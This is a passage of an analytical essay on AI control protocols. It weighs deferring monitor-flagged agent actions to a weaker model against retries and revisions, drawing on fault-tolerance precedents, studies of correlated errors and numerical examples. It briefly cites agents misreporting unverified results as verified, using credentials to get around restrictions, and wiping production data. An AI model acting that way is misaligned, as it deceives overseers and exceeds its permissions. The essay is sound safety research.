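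Neither study tested whether a weaker model would have done the failed steps correctly. The most encouraging evidence comes from the 95 runs Wang and colleagues examined. In 32 of them, something in the record already contradicted the error when the agent made it, so a second model reading the same history would have had a chance to notice. However, these systems already contained several agents, and they usually missed or ignored such evidence. A contradiction appeared before the failure became visible in 68 runs, including those 32, and no agent acted on it in 60 of the 68. In one, a verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

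The timing of the flag also matters. In the question-answering runs, the first fault typically came 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible a median of 5.5 steps later. If the monitor flags the first fault, the weaker model can replace it before it does any damage, but by a later action the wrong belief is already in the history that the weaker model reads. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent to its state just before the first fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the agent would have repeated the fault because it lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping.

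### Recovery blocks

Engineers have used simpler programs as backups for more ambitious ones for half a century. *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations* (Randell and Xu, 2025) traces one such method, the recovery block, to a 1975 paper. *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (Randell, 1978), a reprint of that paper, presents the method as a way to cope with design errors that remain in a program, as well as occasional hardware faults. This makes it a closer precedent for deferring to a weaker model than an ordinary spare part, which protects against breakdowns in a sound design.

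Melliar-Smith (1983) explains the procedure in *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques*, a report for NASA. The computer runs the main program, called the primary alternate, and applies an acceptance test to the result. If the result fails, the computer restores the state from before the program ran and tries another alternate, which has to pass the same test. If every alternate fails, the block fails, and any larger block that contains it tries its own recovery.

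His example sorts a list of numbers. The primary alternate is a fast sorting program, and slower, simpler ones serve as backups. The test checks that the output is in order and that its sum matches the input's. It doesn't check that the output contains the same numbers, because that would take more work. It would therefore accept 2 and 3 as a sorted version of 4 and 1.

Melliar-Smith suggests earlier releases of a program as one source of backups, which closely resembles deferring to an older model. He also describes a proposal from NASA staff for flight control, in which engineers would first build a simple program and validate it at great expense. Later versions might give a smoother ride or save fuel, but they would run only as the primary alternate, with the validated program and its test kept as a backup. The airline could then use the newer program without trusting it completely.

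In his reliability calculation, the rate of undetected errors for a single block is roughly the program's own error rate multiplied by the share of errors the test misses. A test that misses one error in ten would therefore cut errors by about 90%. In the example of 1,000 actions, the same approximation would leave only the 40 mistakes that the monitor missed.

Deferral in the example leaves about 66 errors, more than the calculation predicts, because the calculation assumes that the backup rarely fails. It also leaves out false alarms, which Melliar-Smith expected to be rare because acceptance tests should be much simpler than the programs they check. In the example, false alarms make up 45 of the 105 flags. The calculation also assumes that the backup's errors are independent of the primary's, and he considered this assumption the main reason for doubt. He concluded that recovery blocks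 alone could not make flight control reliable enough, but could protect an already reliable system while engineers changed it.

A recovery block also requires the backup's result to pass the acceptance test, whereas simple deferral runs the weaker model's action without another check. A developer could send that action through the monitor as well. If the monitor caught 60% of the weaker model's 26 mistakes in the example, it would stop about 16 of them, but the software would then need a third option for those cases.

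An acceptance test is usually more specific than an agent's monitor. Avižienis points out that engineers have to design a separate acceptance test for each service. A test for a sorting program checks the result of one job, while a monitor for a coding agent has to judge almost any command a user's task might require.

Restoring the earlier state also removes the effects of the failed program and hides the evidence of the failure from the backup. When an agent defers, the flagged action never runs, so that step leaves nothing to undo. But the effects of earlier actions remain, as do any wrong beliefs in the agent's history.

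### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is a related design for machines that software controls continuously, such as aircraft. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, traces it to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha that describes switching between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with another sorting example. Engineers want to use a fast sorting program they can't verify, so they back it up with a slow, formally verified one. A verified component lets the fast program rearrange the list but not add, delete or change any item, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha notes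 that this would hold even if a person did the fast sorting.

Flight control is harder because software often can't tell whether a particular command is correct. It can more easily check whether a simple backup controller could still keep the aircraft stable after the command. Simplex therefore runs the complex controller's command if the resulting state is safe, even if the command may not be the best one. If the command could lead to instability, Simplex rejects it and uses the simple controller instead.

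Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal controller was new and sophisticated, while its secondary controller used control laws that had been in service on the Boeing 747 for more than 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft in conditions where the secondary controller can keep it stable.

The main thing a weaker language model lacks is proof that it can safely continue from the state the stronger model leaves. In a coding agent, the stronger model can leave a database half migrated, with three renamed columns and a failing test suite. The weaker model may have a good record on tasks it ran from the beginning, but it would probably have reached few such states by itself. The design in *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design (2016)* also requires engineers to verify the logic that decides when to switch, and an agent's monitor rarely meets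 that standard.

A less capable model also isn't simple in Sha's sense. He measures a program's complexity by the number of states engineers still have to check, so a formally verified program has zero complexity. A small language model has fewer parameters than a large one, but nobody can verify its behaviour across all the situations an agent might meet. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's 2001 paper, Foo summarises the paper's conclusion that reliability depends more on having a simple and reliable core than on how different the components are. Swapping one language model for another adds some difference but doesn't provide that core.

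In 1983, Melliar-Smith excluded systems that could choose their own goals and methods, because engineers did not understand them well enough to assess their reliability. The precedents support using a less capable backup in general, but their guarantees depend on verification that neither language model has had.

### When errors rise but harm falls

Simplex switches controllers to avoid danger, and it accepts worse performance in return. Deferral might offer a similar trade, making more errors in total but fewer disastrous ones. Let *c*₁ be the average harm from one of the stronger model's errors on flagged cases, and *c*₂ the average harm from one of the weaker model's. Letting a flagged action run then costs *p·c*₁ on average, and deferring costs *w·c*₂. Deferral lowers expected harm when:

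*w·c*₂ < *p·c*₁

The harm has to be in units that can be added, such as money or hours of repair work. A severity scale from 0 to 10 works only if ten errors of level 1 are as bad as one of level 10.

In the earlier case, deferral raised total errors from 100 to 109. We can now assume that an error that destroys data takes 40 hours to fix and any other error takes one hour. All of these numbers are invented.

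| On the 105 flagged cases | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that destroy data | 6 | 2 |
| Other errors | 54 | 67 |
| All errors | 60 | 69 |
| Total repair time | 294 hours | 147 hours |
| Average per error (*c*₁ or *c*₂) | 4.9 hours | 2.1 hours |
| Average per flagged action (*p·c*₁ or *w·c*₂) | 2.8 hours | 1.4 hours |

Deferral halves the repair time on the flagged cases even though it adds nine errors.

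There are some reasons to expect a difference of this kind. If a monitor looks for dangerous actions, the stronger model's flagged errors will be more harmful than its errors in general, and *c*₁ will be high. The weaker model proposes a new action, which the monitor hasn't picked out for being dangerous. Some harmful errors also take resourcefulness. An agent that uses a credential to get around a restriction has to notice the credential and work out what it opens, and a weaker model might just report that it is stuck.

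The designer of a recovery block makes this trade deliberately, deciding in advance which losses are tolerable and ranking them. In another of Melliar-Smith's examples, a program has to add an item to a stored sequence. If the first two methods fail, the next alternate discards the item and issues a warning. Later alternates discard the old sequence, and the last leaves an empty one. Each result is worse than the one before, but the surrounding program can continue with any of them.

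One objection is that a less capable model isn't necessarily less harmful. Deleting a database takes one short command, and a model that doesn't recognise a production address is more likely to run it there. The 747's control laws made a safe backup because they had a long record in service; being less sophisticated would not have been enough on its own. A weaker model might also fail to see that its action was dangerous and go ahead where a better model would have stopped to ask.

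In this example, four more cases of destroyed data would reverse the result. If the weaker model destroyed data five times instead of twice, repairs would take 264 hours, still slightly less than the stronger model's 294. With six such errors, repairs would take 303 hours, and deferring would do more harm than letting the flagged actions run. The decision therefore depends on a few rare events, which are much harder to count reliably than ordinary errors.

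Existing fault classifications don't help much here. In 92 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues studied, no action changed a shared or outside system, so their data can't show which kinds of fault do the most damage. Their software-company case suggests that very few actions may cause the damage. Only two of the agent's 98 actions, renaming the account and sending the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent.

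A developer can make *c*₂ low by limiting what the weaker model is allowed to do, without relying on its character. Sha's sorting system works this way, since the fast program cannot delete an item. If the weaker model could act only on a scratch copy of the database, and each error there lost at most an hour, then getting all 105 flagged cases wrong would lose at most 105 hours. But the same limit would also protect against the stronger model's errors. If the stronger model still made 60 errors within it, at most 60 hours would be lost, compared with up to 69 hours for the weaker model's 69 errors.

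## The case against deferring: flags gather the hard cases

Deferral works well on slips, but slips on easy steps may be a small part of what a monitor flags. The stronger model makes more of its mistakes on difficult steps, so those steps produce more flags. They also tend to produce more false alarms, because correct work is harder to recognise there. The weaker model usually falls furthest behind on the same steps. Deferral reduces errors only if the weaker model's error rate on flagged cases, *w*, is below the monitor's precision. The weaker model's average error rate is likely to be lower than *w*, because it comes mostly from ordinary work.

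### Difficulty as a common cause

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, modeled programs that programmers write separately to the same specification. For each input, they consider the share of programmers whose program would fail on it. The chance that two separately written programs both fail on that input is the square of this share.

Suppose half of the inputs make no program fail, and each input in the other half makes 20% of programs fail. The average program then fails on 10% of inputs. Two programs fail together on 4% of the difficult half, which is 2% of all inputs, twice the 1% expected if their failures were independent. If one program has failed, the input must be difficult, so the other program's chance of failing is 20% rather than its average of 10%. Eckhardt and Lee prove that separately written programs fail independently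 only if all the inputs that occur in use are equally difficult. Programs can therefore fail together more often than chance even if their programmers never talked to each other and made different mistakes.

Their model draws both programs from one population, whereas a stronger and a weaker language model have different error rates on the same step. The reasoning carries over with a small change:

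share of actions both models get wrong = (stronger model's average error rate × weaker model's average error rate) + covariance

The covariance is positive if the steps that are harder for one model also tend to be harder for the other.

Difficulty can also widen the capability gap. In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) tested several models in MiniGrid, a simulated grid in which an agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. When the models could see the whole grid, GPT-5.2 failed in 1% of episodes and Qwen3-235B in 7.5%. In a preliminary test where they could see only part of it, GPT-5.2 failed in 13.5% and Qwen3-235B in about 80%, so the gap grew from 6.5 percentage points to about 66. For the smaller Qwen3-80B, the gap to GPT-5.2 grew only from 13.5 points to 23.5. The gap can't keep growing with difficulty, because both models fail every time on a task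 neither can do. But an agent worth deploying presumably spends little time on such tasks.

### A worked example with three levels of difficulty

Suppose 700 of an agent's 1,000 actions are easy, 200 are medium and 100 are hard. The monitor catches 60% of the stronger model's mistakes at every difficulty level, but its false-alarm rate rises with difficulty. Within each level, the stronger and weaker models err independently. The rates are invented, and the fractions are averages over many such sets of actions.

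| | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 700 | 200 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Stronger model's error rate | 1% | 8% | 40% | 6.3% |
| Weaker model's error rate | 3% | 30% | 85% | 16.6% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 5% | 25% | 3.3% |
| Mistakes flagged | 4.2 | 9.6 | 24 | 37.8 |
| Correct actions flagged | 6.9 | 9.2 | 15 | 31.1 |
| Precision | 38% | 51% | 62% | 55% |
| Weaker model's errors on flagged actions | 0.3 | 5.6 | 33.2 | 39.1 |

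Without deferral, the stronger model makes 63 errors, of which the monitor misses about 25. A developer who knew only the weaker model's average error rate would expect it to get 16.6% of the 69 flagged actions wrong, or about 11. Adding the 25 missed errors gives a predicted total of about 37, far fewer than the original 63.

Calculating by difficulty level gives about 64 errors per 1,000 actions, slightly more than without deferral. Hard actions are a tenth of the agent's work but more than half of the flagged actions, and the weaker model gets 85% of the hard ones wrong. Its error rate on all flagged actions is 57%, more than three times its average and just above the agent's 55% on the same actions (the monitor's precision). Both models err on 39 of the 1,000 actions, compared with about 10 if their errors were unrelated, even though difficulty is the only thing connecting their errors.

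If the software defers only the easy and medium flags and lets the flagged hard actions run, the total falls to about 55. The hard flags have the highest precision of the three levels, so a developer who deferred only the monitor's most reliable flags would defer the wrong ones. The software needs to estimate difficulty before it chooses who acts, but the estimate can be rough. The total would still be about 58 if the software mistook a third of the hard flags for easier ones.

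Most of the errors that deferring adds come from false alarms on hard actions. Among the flagged hard actions, the weaker model corrects about 4 of the 24 mistakes and replaces about 13 of the 15 correct actions with wrong ones. If the monitor spread its 31 false alarms randomly over correct actions, most would fall on easy actions, which the weaker model nearly always gets right. Deferring every flag would then lower total errors from 63 to about 53. The case against deferring therefore depends heavily on whether monitors reject correct work more often when it is hard.

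### Correct work the monitor cannot follow

Experiments on exam-style questions support this assumption. *Variation in Verification* graded problems by how often 15 models solved them, then had each model check the others' answers. As problems got harder, the checkers accepted a smaller share of correct answers, while the share of wrong answers they caught showed no clear trend. These results match the rising false-alarm rate and constant recall in the example.

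The checkers often worked out their own answer and compared it with the one they were checking. On hard problems, their own answers were wrong more often, so they rejected correct ones. Another language model read the checkers' reasoning and judged that 39.1% of the false rejections in the hard set contained such a mistake.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines a judge that grades other models only by comparing their answers with its own. Such a judge gives credit for wrong answers it shares and can't give credit for right answers to questions it gets wrong, so it underrates models more accurate than itself.

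The monitor and the weaker model may have similar abilities, so deferring may repeat the monitor's mistake. If the monitor rejects a correct migration command because it would have chosen a different one, the weaker model may well choose that one too. The risk is greatest if one model does both jobs. It flags the action because it would have chosen another, and the software then uses its choice.

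Some evidence also suggests that the problem may be small. In *Variation in Verification*, most checkers accepted correct answers more than 70% of the time, and the rate approached 100% for answers from the strongest models. If false alarms are that rare, deferral can turn few correct actions into errors. However, this comparison used only problems that every answering model had solved at least once, which leaves out many of the hardest.

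*Hard2Verify* (2025) also provides some evidence that a monitor may not need to be as capable as the model it checks. Three models wrote solutions to very difficult mathematics problems and then judged each step of their own work. On nearly all the problems, the share of steps they judged correctly was higher than the share they had got right. That is a low standard, though, because a checker that approved every step would match the share the model had got right without catching any mistakes. The models were also checking themselves, so the comparison doesn't test a weaker checker directly.

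### When the weaker model makes the same mistakes

Two models can share mistakes for reasons other than difficulty, such as similar training data or an ambiguous instruction. In the example, the weaker model would then err more often on the steps the stronger model got wrong than on other steps at the same level. Suppose its error rate on those steps is 30% at the easy level, 60% at the medium level and 95% at the hard level. Its overall error rate at each level is unchanged, so it errs slightly less often than before on the steps the stronger model got right. At the extreme, it errs on every step the stronger model got wrong.

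| Errors within each level | No deferral | All flags deferred | Easy and medium flags deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 63 | 64 | 55 |
| Partly shared | 63 | 69 | 59 |
| Fully shared | 63 | 77 | 65 |

If the weaker model gets wrong every flagged action that the agent gets wrong, deferring can only replace correct actions with wrong ones, so it raises the total error rate at every difficulty level. With less overlap, deferring the easy and medium flags helps until the weaker model also errs on about four-fifths of the agent's flagged mistakes at those levels.

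In a classic experiment on shared errors, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether several versions of a program could safely vote on an answer, which works best if the versions fail on different inputs. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, they had 27 students at two universities separately write the same program, which used radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more.

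Twenty-three of the programs passed more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. On two tests, eight programs failed. The students also gave similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had been hardest.

When programs share errors, a backup's average reliability can be a poor guide to how it will do on another program's failures, as two extreme pairs show. Program 8 failed 323 tests. Program 20, from the other university, failed 936, fewer than one in a thousand, but these included all 323 that program 8 had failed, so as a backup it would have corrected none of them. Program 22 was the least reliable of all, with 9,656 failures, but it failed only 36 of those 323 tests and would have corrected the other 287. Its failure rate on the 323 was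 still 11%, compared with about 1% overall.

Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other applications, and the programs they tested were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Supporters of program voting disputed the findings. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misstating what the experiment had done.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry tests. On a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against about 115 expected by chance. Most of the faulty programs got the same two conditions wrong, which check whether three points fit inside a circle. Many computed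 the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the agent or the language often didn't change which inputs a program failed on. Among pairs of faulty programs from different agents, 87 of 158 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Letting three programs vote still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very poor program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. The worst 5% of single programs each failed at least 429 times, and the worst 5% of groups of three failed at least 419 times, so voting did little about the fault that many programs shared. Voting also has an advantage over deferral, because one bad program can't outvote two good ones.

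The three-level example needs evidence about errors that models share even when difficulty is roughly constant. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) come closest to providing it in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, which compares programs written for the same problem. They had 12 models solve 224 programming problems, discarded solutions that failed basic checks, and recorded which of the remaining tests each program failed. On ordinary tests, 65.9% of pairs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance, compared with 71.8% on edge cases such as maximum-size inputs. Part of the overlap arises because some tests within a problem are harder than others.

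The overlap also varied widely between models. On a scale where zero means independent failures, GPT-OSS and Gemini-2.0-flash scored 0.80, while two weak models, Claude-3.0-Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-v2, scored 2.40. Stronger models generally had more distinctive failures, which slightly strengthens the case for deferral.

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, which seems to be the opposite result, but they measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They analysed 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. On the first set, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong options. Whether deferring helps depends instead on how often the weaker model is wrong when the stronger model is, as in the overlap that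 Nogueira and colleagues measure. If both are wrong, it makes no difference whether the weaker model proposes the same wrong command or a different one.

The same caution applies to other striking figures. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), which compares 700 pairs of models on graduate-level science questions, notes that almost all models fall for certain wrong options, so raw agreement can overstate what two particular models have in common.

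In the Colombian results, the best model got 9.5% of the questions wrong, but all 15 models were wrong together on only 1.6%. For about five in six of the best model's mistakes, then, some weaker model had the right answer. However, a developer who sets up deferral has to choose one weaker model in advance, without knowing which will be right on a given question. A majority vote of the 15 was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best model alone.

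Shared errors also appear outside exams and programming. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people in a crowd. Some of this may come from surprising events, which mislead any forecaster who reasons sensibly from the same news. None of these studies measured a weaker model's error rate on an agent's flagged actions, so they suggest that shared errors are likely but don't show how much they would affect deferral.

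### Why systems usually defer upward

Most systems that switch models mid-task instead send doubtful steps from a small model to a larger one. It then helps that flags are concentrated on hard steps, because the larger model helps most there. Suppose the weaker model in the three-level example proposes every action and the stronger one replaces the flagged actions, with the same recall and false-alarm rates. Total errors fall from 166 to about 92, with only 117 actions flagged. On the 55 flagged actions that are hard, errors fall from 51 to about 22.

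In ReDAct, a small model proposes each action, and the software calculates the model's uncertainty from the probabilities it gave to the words of the proposal. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, a large model reasons about the step afresh and chooses the action.

Piatrashyn and colleagues tested the method on 400 simulated household tasks in ALFWorld. Qwen3-80B completed 68% of them alone. When GPT-5.2 chose about 15% of the actions, the success rate rose to 81%. GPT-5.2 alone completed 78%, and the difference is within sampling error. In MiniGrid, the combination succeeded in 95% of episodes, up from 86% for the small model alone, but GPT-5.2 alone succeeded in 99%.

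Handing randomly chosen steps to GPT-5.2 raised the success rate in ALFWorld to 77%, so most of the gain didn't depend on finding the right steps. The uncertainty signal was fairly weak. Given a wrong step and a right one, as judged by GPT-5.2, the small model had been more uncertain about the wrong one only 68% of the time. That is enough for deferring upward, because a false alarm usually just hands a step to a model that can also do it. When an agent defers to a weaker model, random flags add errors, so any gain depends much more on the monitor flagging the right steps. ReDAct's success is therefore little reason to expect such deferral to help.

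The ALFWorld runs also suggest that agents create some of the hard cases themselves. Calls to the large model came mostly late in an episode, and Piatrashyn and colleagues attribute this to the small model becoming more uncertain as it got further into a bad course of action. If an agent's flags also come mostly late, a weaker model will often take over a long history that already contains mistakes.

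### The reply from slips

The argument from difficulty doesn't apply to slips on easy actions. In the three-level example, about 4 of the stronger model's flagged errors were on easy actions, and deferring the flagged easy actions to the weaker model reduced those errors to 0.3. The overall result was also close. If the stronger model had made 14 slips on the 700 easy actions instead of 7, deferring every flag, including the hard ones, would have lowered total errors from 70 to about 67.

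How well the weaker model handles a flagged action depends on the difficulty of that step, not of the whole task. An agent can carry out a complicated migration correctly and then type the wrong folder name in the clean-up command. If a fixed rule flags mostly slips like this, the weaker model's average error rate might be a reasonable guide to how it would do on them.

The faults that Knight and Leveson describe lend some support to this reply. Their two examples of uncorrelated faults were slips: one programmer forgot to set a function's result on one path, and another typed the wrong index for a coordinate, which made that program fail 1,297 tests. Their two examples of shared faults were misunderstandings of geometry and computer arithmetic. In one, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true at limited precision.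 A second programmer would probably not have typed the same wrong index, but might well have shared the misunderstanding.

However, Knight and Leveson also suggest that compilers and testing may remove faults unique to one programmer more easily than faults that several programmers share. Coding agents run compilers and tests too. If an agent has already corrected most of its slips this way, a larger proportion of the cases left for its monitor would be hard, and a weaker model would have less to repair.

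## The case for letting the stronger model try again

A developer can avoid the weaker model's trouble with hard steps by returning flagged actions to the stronger model. The argument for this is that a flag is a good reason to reconsider an action, but not to switch to a less capable model. The software could also pause and ask a human, which may be the safest choice when one is available.

### Three ways to look again

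Suppose the monitor flags the migration command that gives the production address as the shadow database. The simplest response is to discard the command and ask the stronger model for the next action again, with the same task and history and no mention of the flag. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the second command may differ from the first. This works well if the model normally gets the address right and the first command was a one-off mistake.

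In a revision, the software also shows the model its first command and the monitor's objection, for instance that the address belongs to the live website. The objection may point out something the model overlooked, but it also pressures the model to change a command that may have been right.

In an environment check, the software looks up a relevant fact and gives it to the model, which then keeps or changes its command. For example, the software could run a read-only query that counts the tables at the address. An empty scratch database would have none, while the production database in the July incident had 22.

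### The same sum with a second attempt

Let *s* be the share of flagged cases on which the stronger model's second attempt is wrong. The earlier formula applies with *s* in place of *w*:

new error rate = *e* − *f*(*p* − *s*)

Trying again lowers the total error rate if *s* is below *p*, and it beats deferral if *s* is below *w*.

In the example of 1,000 actions, suppose the second attempt repeats 70% of the 60 caught mistakes and turns 10% of the 45 false alarms into mistakes. That leaves 42 of the caught mistakes and adds 4 or 5 new ones. With the 40 mistakes the monitor missed, the total falls from 100 to about 87. The table compares this with the two weaker models from the earlier calculations.

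| Response to the 105 flags | Caught mistakes still wrong | False alarms spoiled | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the action run | 60 | 0 | 100 |
| Stronger model tries again | 42 | 4.5 | 87 |
| Weaker model that errs on 25% of flagged cases | 15 | 11 | 66 |
| Weaker model that errs on 85% of caught mistakes and 40% of false alarms | 51 | 18 | 109 |

The second attempt has an *s* of 44%, so it does better than one of these weaker models and worse than the other. Its break-even precision is only 25%, because it spoils so few correct actions. But trying again also helps less as the agent improves. After the upgrade described earlier, the monitor catches 12 mistakes and raises 49 false alarms. At the same rates, a second attempt would fix about 4 of those mistakes and spoil about 5 correct actions, raising total errors from 20 to about 21.

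The result depends mostly on how often the model repeats its mistake. If every mistake were bad luck on a step of average difficulty, the second attempt would be wrong only 10% of the time, and total errors would fall to about 50. If the model repeated every mistake, total errors would rise to between 104 and 105, because the model would also get wrong some correct actions that had been flagged by mistake.

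### Bad luck and hard tasks

*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) distinguishes three reasons why a coding agent fails: the issue is hard for most models, the model is weak in general, or the particular run went badly. A retry is likely to help only with a bad run.

Models often fail tasks that they solve on other attempts. Shi and Assunção analysed public data in which two Llama models each attempted 522 programming issues at least four times. Differences between runs of the same model on the same issue accounted for 42% of the variation in outcomes, and the difficulty of the issue for 53%. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues examined two newer models that had each attempted 500 tasks ten times (*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, 2026). One model had both successes and failures on 41% of the tasks, and the other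 on 35%. In one example, an agent solved one issue in the Django web framework nine times out of ten and another only one time in ten. A retry after a failure would probably work on the first issue and fail on the second.

However, a monitor may mostly flag hard issues like the second one. Shi and Assunção illustrate this with an imaginary agent that solves 90% of easy issues and 10% of hard ones. Suppose the monitor flags all the hard issues because it can recognise a hard issue but can't tell whether a particular run is going well. Out of 500 hard issues, the agent solves 50 and fails 450. Fresh attempts would repair 45 of the failures and lose 45 of the successes, for no net gain.

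The same reasoning applies to single actions. If a monitor detects only that a step is hard, and a second attempt is as likely to fail as the first (*s* = *p*), retrying doesn't change the expected error rate. Retrying helps only if the flag also reflects a problem with the particular action, such as a wrong address.

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, tested restarts on real programming issues and got nearly this result. They trained a small monitor to stop runs that seemed likely to fail, then had the same model start again from scratch. The agent, Qwen3.6-27B, normally solved 66.6% of the issues. At the monitor's loosest setting, the published percentages imply that it stopped 194 of 500 test runs, of which 114 would have failed and 80 would have succeeded. Restarting turned 23 of the failures into successes and 22 of the successes into failures, so the success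 rate rose by only 0.2 percentage points. The agent failed 58.2% of the stopped runs after restarting, compared with the 58.8% it would have failed without the interruption.

Keeping some of the earlier work made a large difference. In a second version, the restarted agent could inspect the code edits from the stopped run and apply or discard them, but it didn't see the old conversation. This version repaired 33 failures and lost only 7 successes, raising the success rate to 71.8%. The gain came partly from preserving runs that would have succeeded if they hadn't been stopped, since an agent with a nearly finished solution no longer had to find it again. This version used 44% more tokens than running the agent once, compared with 18% more for a plain restart.

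These monitors judge whole runs, often from early evidence. Given a failed run and a successful run of the same task, the early monitors that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined identified the failed one only 50% to 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A monitor that checks a single command and is told which address belongs to the live database has much better evidence about that action, so fresh attempts should do better with it than the restart results suggest.

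### Wrong beliefs survive a second attempt

A model can also repeat a mistake because its history contains a wrong conclusion. If the agent decided twenty steps ago that the production address belonged to a test copy, a new attempt at the migration command starts from that same conclusion.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured when an agent's chances of success disappear. They took 47 failed programming runs, reconstructed the state of the computer at many points in each, and repeatedly had the agent continue from there. In one run, the agent succeeded in 9 of 32 attempts when restarted just before a file search that turned its attention to the wrong part of the code, and in none of 32 when restarted just after it.

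The largest drop typically came 28% of the way through a run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came no later than the agent's first edit, so the agent had usually gone wrong while still reading files. A monitor that waits for a dangerous edit may flag a step from which the agent will almost certainly fail, however often it retries it. The software would have to rewind to before the agent formed the wrong belief.

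Shen and colleagues estimate that restarting at the best measured points would raise success on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%, assuming that the software never restarts a run that would have succeeded. When they tested these restarts with 240 new runs, 39% succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. Finding the points took about 331 continuations per failed run, far too many for live use.

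Language models that read the record of a run chose poor points to restart from. Shen and colleagues calculated that restarting where one of four OpenAI models placed the first mistake would lower the success rate by 3 to 8 percentage points. The two newest models also reported mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs. In failed runs, the agent's chance of success had not dropped at about two-thirds of the steps the four models picked, so there was no loss at those steps for a retry to recover.

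### What an objection can add

Revision gives the model a reason to choose differently, which can help when a fresh attempt would repeat the mistake. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* directly compares revision with a fresh attempt. Its checks flagged 55 runs with wrong results, for instance because the agent's stated total didn't match the figures its tools had returned. The software rewound each run to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts, gave the agent one of several messages, and let it continue.

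| What the agent received | Wrong runs corrected |
|---|---|
| Nothing new (a fresh attempt) | 16% |
| A general instruction to check its work | 36% |
| The name of the check that had failed | 45% |
| The failed check and the values involved | 36% |
| An instruction to use its calculator | 28% |

Only the improvement from naming the failed check remained statistically significant after a correction for testing several messages. The agent may mainly have needed to know which part of its work to look at. Giving it the answer didn't seem to matter, because 26 of the 55 messages with values contained the correct total and still did no better.

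With these repair rates, and again assuming that 10% of false alarms are spoiled, the 1,000-action example would have about 95 total errors with a fresh attempt and about 78 with a revision after the model is told the problem. Across all 120 runs, naming the failed check raised success from 52% to 73%. It spoiled no correct runs, but the checks hadn't flagged any, so the experiment couldn't measure how often a model abandons correct work after an objection.

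Huang and Mueller (2025), in *Automated Hallucination Correction for AI Agents*, tested revision on messages and tool calls before they took effect, a setup closer to the migration case. They work for Cleanlab, which sells the scoring tool they used. The agent ran on GPT-5 and handled simulated customers in Tau²-Bench, a benchmark covering airline, retail and telecom service. The tool ran on GPT-4.1-mini and scored each of the agent's messages. If the score was low, the agent saw its message again with an explanation of the problem and wrote another. The new message replaced the old one only if it scored higher.

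One customer wanted to exchange an item for a wool overcoat or peacoat, and the agent tried to look up a fleece jacket. After the objection, the agent told the customer there were no coats but there were fleece jackets. This looks like a slip the stronger model could easily correct once it noticed.

Huang and Mueller report higher success in all three domains. Their headline figure, a cut in failures of up to 50%, doesn't separate revision from their other method, which passed doubtful conversations to human staff. Keeping the higher-scoring message should protect some correct actions from bad revisions. It offers less protection when the scores are based on a misreading of the task, because the same misreading that gave the original a low score may give a wrong replacement a higher one.

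Some outside evidence comes from AgentTether, a separate system that diagnoses failed runs and repeats them with guidance. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* reports that AgentTether repaired 59% of failed banking tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark from the same family. But AgentTether acts only after a run has failed, so this figure doesn't measure the harm from objecting to correct work.

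### Talking a model out of the right answer

An objection can do a lot of harm when the model's first answer was right. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, gave GPT-4o-mini a mathematics problem that it almost always solved, then sent a scripted reply insisting on a plausible wrong answer. The model ended with a wrong answer in 62 of 100 trials. They chose the problem because it had this effect, and the model is old, so 62% is closer to a worst case than a typical rate.

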